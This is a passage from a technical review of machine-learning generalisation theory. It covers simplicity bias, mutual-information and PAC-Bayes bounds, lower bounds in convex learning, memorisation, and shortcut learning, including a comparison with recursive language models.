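As the cap was raised further, error grew in proportion to it when functions were picked at random from those that fit. Error hardly changed for the network with a spread of 1, because that network rarely learned complex functions even when they were allowed. An explicit limit therefore helped the learner that had no bias towards simple functions, but did almost nothing for the network that had one. This directly supports, on a small problem, Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that a penalty may add little to what training already does.

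Mingard and colleagues distinguish why networks generalise at all from how to improve a network that already generalises, and they address only the first question. A complexity penalty mostly concerns the second, where the differences are often a few percentage points. They could not make the preference for simplicity much stronger, so they did not test the effect of a penalty that does. They warn that too strong a preference makes complex functions hard to find, citing Shah and others on the pitfalls of simplicity bias.

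### When high entropy means a short description

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) uses "entropy" to mean the logarithm of the share of all weight settings that give a certain training loss and test accuracy. Identifying a region that takes up a share $2^{-k}$ of the space takes about $k$ bits, so high entropy here means a short description. The reverse is true for the entropy of a network's rounded weights.

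The task was to tell apart two arms of a spiral, with 40 training points and networks of three or four small hidden layers. Weights sampled at random from all those with a given training loss had an average test accuracy of 83% to 87%, while networks trained to the same loss by gradient descent reached 71% to 78%. Simple solutions again did better, but gradient descent found them less often than random sampling did. This result conflicts with the assumption that training behaves much like random sampling from the networks that fit the training data, an assumption that Mingard and colleagues support with their own comparisons.

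Zhang limited the sampled weights to a fixed range but does not mention doing the same for the trained weights, which may explain part of the difference. If the difference is real, an explicit penalty could still improve on ordinary training. An L2 penalty did raise the accuracy of the sampled networks at low training loss, but this shows only that the penalty changed which solutions were typical.

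### Accurate learners that must hold a lot of information

In convex learning, a simpler setting than deep networks, a small gap can provably require a large amount of information in the weights. The learner chooses a list of $d$ numbers, $w$, to minimise an average loss. The loss on each example is a convex function of $w$, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The loss also cannot change much faster than $w$ does. Suitable versions of gradient descent get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible expected loss after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, however large $d$ is.

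In *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, Livni (2023) uses a very easy problem of this type. Each example $z$ is a list of $d$ coin tosses, each recorded as $1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, and the loss is the squared distance $\|w-z\|^2$. The best $w$ is the true average of $z$, so the learner only has to estimate the bias of each coin.

Suppose the coins are fair and the learner returns the average of its $n$ training examples. The expected gap between training and test loss is then exactly $2/n$ in any dimension. But the learner's output contains the number of heads for every coin, which takes about 6 bits per coin when $n$ is 1,000. The table compares the gap with Xu and Raginsky's mutual-information bound, computed using only the fact that this loss lies between 0 and 4.

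| Dimension $d$ | True gap | Information in the weights | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 6 bits | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 6,000 bits | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 6 million bits | 183 |

A sharper form of the bound would avoid the problem in this example. In high dimensions the coin tosses average out, so the loss of any fixed $w$ barely varies between examples. Setting $\sigma$ to this actual variation keeps the bound at 0.18 in every dimension. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* that this fix does not work for convex problems in general.

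A learner could also round its answer to save bits. Livni proves that this cannot remove the dependence on $d$. If a learner needs $m$ examples to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss, there is a distribution of coins for which

$$I(W;S) \ge c\,\frac{d}{\varepsilon^5 m^6},$$

where $c$ is a constant. For a fixed accuracy and number of examples, the information must grow in proportion to the dimension. The proof shows that a learner cannot separate a coin's bias from the luck of the sample:

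1. Give each coin an average value drawn at random between −1/3 and 1/3, counting its tosses as 1 or −1. The learner sees the tosses but not this average.
2. A learner that ignored the data and always guessed zero would have an expected squared error of 1/27 per coin. An accurate learner must do better than this on average.
3. By a result from privacy research called the fingerprinting lemma, the learner's squared error and a weighted correlation must add up to at least 1/27. The correlation is between the learner's error on a coin and the chance excess of heads in its sample. Reducing the squared error therefore requires the correlation.
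4. A correlation between two quantities implies that each holds information about the other. Livni proves a minimum amount for a given correlation.
5. The coins are independent, so these amounts add up over the $d$ coordinates.

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ with 100 examples, the constants in the proof guarantee a single nat of information only if the dimension $d$ is above about $10^{30}$, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a network of any practical size. Nobody tried to make those constants realistic, though, and the fair-coin example shows that a natural learner can hold far more information than the theorem guarantees.

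### Measures that condition on the data

One reply is that $I(W;S)$ is the wrong measure, because a learner that memorised one very detailed example could hold as many bits as one that memorised many. Steinke and Zakynthinou's conditional measure avoids this problem. Like the bound behind Lyu and colleagues' penalty, it uses coin tosses to pick the training examples from pairs, but it measures how much information the trained weights contain about the tosses, so each training example can contribute at most one bit, whatever the dimension.

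The conditional measure solves a problem in classification. When a learner has to find a cut-off on a line that separates positive examples above it from negative ones below, the original measure can be unlimited because the exact position of the cut-off may need unlimited precision. The conditional measure still gives nearly the best possible guarantee. Haghifam and colleagues also cite a proof that, for a classifier with no training errors, the expected test error equals a related mutual information.

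Livni asked whether conditioning would also fix the bounds in convex learning. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that it does not. For a suitable convex problem, every learner that reliably gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss must, on some source of data, reveal at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits about the tosses. The best learners also need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples. The bound on the gap depends on the ratio of bits to examples, so it stays roughly constant even as the learner's actual error becomes as small as we like.

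More data would eventually tighten the bound, because a learner can always train on just $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples and ignore the others, so that its output reveals nothing about them. But the bound would need about $1/\varepsilon^4$ examples to guarantee an error of $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, that is 100 million examples, although 10,000 are enough to learn.

The information can be used to identify training examples. Attias and colleagues describe an adversary that can recognise a constant fraction of the training examples from the learner's output, while rarely mistaking a new example for one of them. A penalty that pushed the information below this minimum would make the learner less accurate on at least one source of data, because learning some problems well involves memorisation.

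### How gradient descent can mark its training set

Haghifam and colleagues construct a case of harmless memorisation. Each example is a list of random zeros and ones, long enough that some positions are zero in all $n$ training examples. Their loss function keeps most weights very close to zero, but gradient descent moves the weight at each of these all-zero positions by one small step.

With 100 training examples, there are about 15,000 such positions, and each of their weights moves by about 0.0004. These shifts barely affect the loss, and the gap between training and test loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. But anyone who sees the weights can find these positions and tell that any example with a one in any of them was not in the training set. A new example would almost certainly have ones in thousands of them.

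Adding noise to the weights does not help. Many studies of deep networks use noise to erase details that don't affect predictions, as the bits-back argument does. Here, noise strong enough to hide the marks adds up over so many dimensions that it raises the loss. Haghifam and colleagues prove that no level of noise gives a useful bound, and that PAC-Bayes bounds fail in the same way. They conclude that this casts some doubt on using such noise to study deep networks.

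That doubt seems only partly justified. The problem Haghifam and colleagues use has about $2\times10^{34}$ dimensions for 100 examples. Attias and colleagues need a dimension of at least order $n^2\log n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. For 50,000 examples, that is about 27 billion, ignoring constant factors. Haghifam and colleagues also add the same amount of noise to every weight, whereas Dziugaite and Roy trained a separate noise level for each. As Haghifam and colleagues acknowledge, information bounds have already given non-vacuous guarantees for deep networks trained with noisy gradient steps.

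The proofs refute the general claim that a small gap between training and test loss requires the weights to hold little information about the training data. They concern convex problems, which are easier than training a deep network, so the convexity of these problems is no reason to expect the claim to hold for deep networks. Whether ordinary networks need to hold this much information about their training data is an empirical question that the proofs don't settle.

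### Why no bound can be tight for every target

The dependence on the target also limits what any bound can achieve, even for classification. Suppose a network fits 64 of the 128 Boolean patterns, and we bound its error rate on the other 64 using only the training data and the trained network. Suppose also that the bound holds with 95% probability whatever the target is.

If the target is a completely random function, the training labels contain no information about the other 64 answers. The network then gets about half of them wrong, and more than 40% wrong in about 95% of cases. To be valid, the bound must therefore be at least 40% for all but about 5% of the possible sets of training labels. But for every set of labels, one possible target is the function the network learned, and for that target its true error is zero. The bound is the same for both targets because the training data and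 the network are the same.

A valid bound can therefore be low for only a small share of label sets, and its designers must choose which ones before they see the data. With a code, they do this by giving some functions short descriptions. Valle Pérez and colleagues chose functions that random networks often compute and calculated a PAC-Bayes bound for convolutional networks trained on 10,000 images whose classes had been merged into two.

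| Dataset | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% |

The bound is informative for the first two datasets but barely better than guessing for CIFAR-10. This looseness is a less serious problem than the reversed rankings that Dziugaite and colleagues, and Zhang and Louis, found for other measures, because a loose bound can still rank networks correctly.

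### Are real data simple?

People usually defend simplicity by arguing that real tasks are nothing like random functions, and there is good evidence for this. Blier and Ollivier used a prequential code to describe the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in far fewer bits than the labels take without a model. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the probability of a random network fitting the training labels fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more labels with wrong ones.

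However, both measurements use codes built from neural networks. They show that the labels are simple in the networks' own code, which good generalisation requires, but not that the data are simple in any wider sense. Mingard and colleagues go further and suggest that the success of networks across many sciences reflects something deep about the structure of nature. That may be right, but people tend to use networks, and report on them, for tasks where they work well, so a list of successes cannot settle how common those tasks are.

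*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues, by contrast, that hard problems are unlikely to have trivial solutions. Evolution took millions of years to solve vision, and engineers have struggled with it for decades. When a very simple system seems to have solved such a problem, it has probably learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in this dataset but has little to do with the concept the label represents. The paper recommends using a deliberately small network to detect shortcuts. If even that network can solve the task, the dataset probably contains one.

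The two positions are compatible. The labels of a photograph collection can be far simpler than random labels even if the correct rule for recognising the objects takes many thousands of bits to describe. The danger is that a complexity penalty may favour a shorter, incorrect rule that also fits the training data.

### Short rules that fail on other data

Suppose that checking for water correctly sorts 95% of a collection's photographs into boats and cars. This rule is wrong on 5% of both the training photographs and new ones from the same source, so the gap between its training and test loss is about zero. Correcting its mistakes takes 0.29 bits per label. If a rule based on shape makes no mistakes but takes 10,000 more bits to describe, MDL selects the water rule until there are about 35,000 photographs. If the water rule happens to be right for every photograph from this source, MDL selects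 it however many photographs there are.

The water rule then has low complexity, no gap and no test errors, but it will fail on a photograph of a boat in a car park. Test loss is computed on new examples from the same source as the training data, so none of these measures would reveal the problem.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* reports a case where low complexity and a small gap do not occur together, in language models that solve problems in steps. An ordinary model writes every step into one long text and can read all of it. A recursive model opens a separate text for each subproblem and passes only the answer back. For example, if the problem is to double 2, square the result and add 1, the recursive model would do the doubling without seeing the rest of the calculation.

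The ordinary model needed more examples than the recursive model but caught up with it on new problems from the training source. Its accuracy fell sharply on solutions modestly longer than those in training, while the recursive model's stayed high. The ordinary model can learn shortcuts, such as copying an earlier value that always equals the answer in the training data. The paper proves that a learner that picks the shortest rule fitting its training data can be perfect on complete solutions from the training source, yet fail when given one of the subproblems alone.

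The recursive model's advantage comes from hiding the surrounding text, not from a weaker preference for simplicity. Hiding that text is equivalent to giving every rule that uses it an infinite description length, then choosing the shortest remaining rule. This change of code removes the shortcut, but someone has to know in advance which parts of the text are irrelevant.
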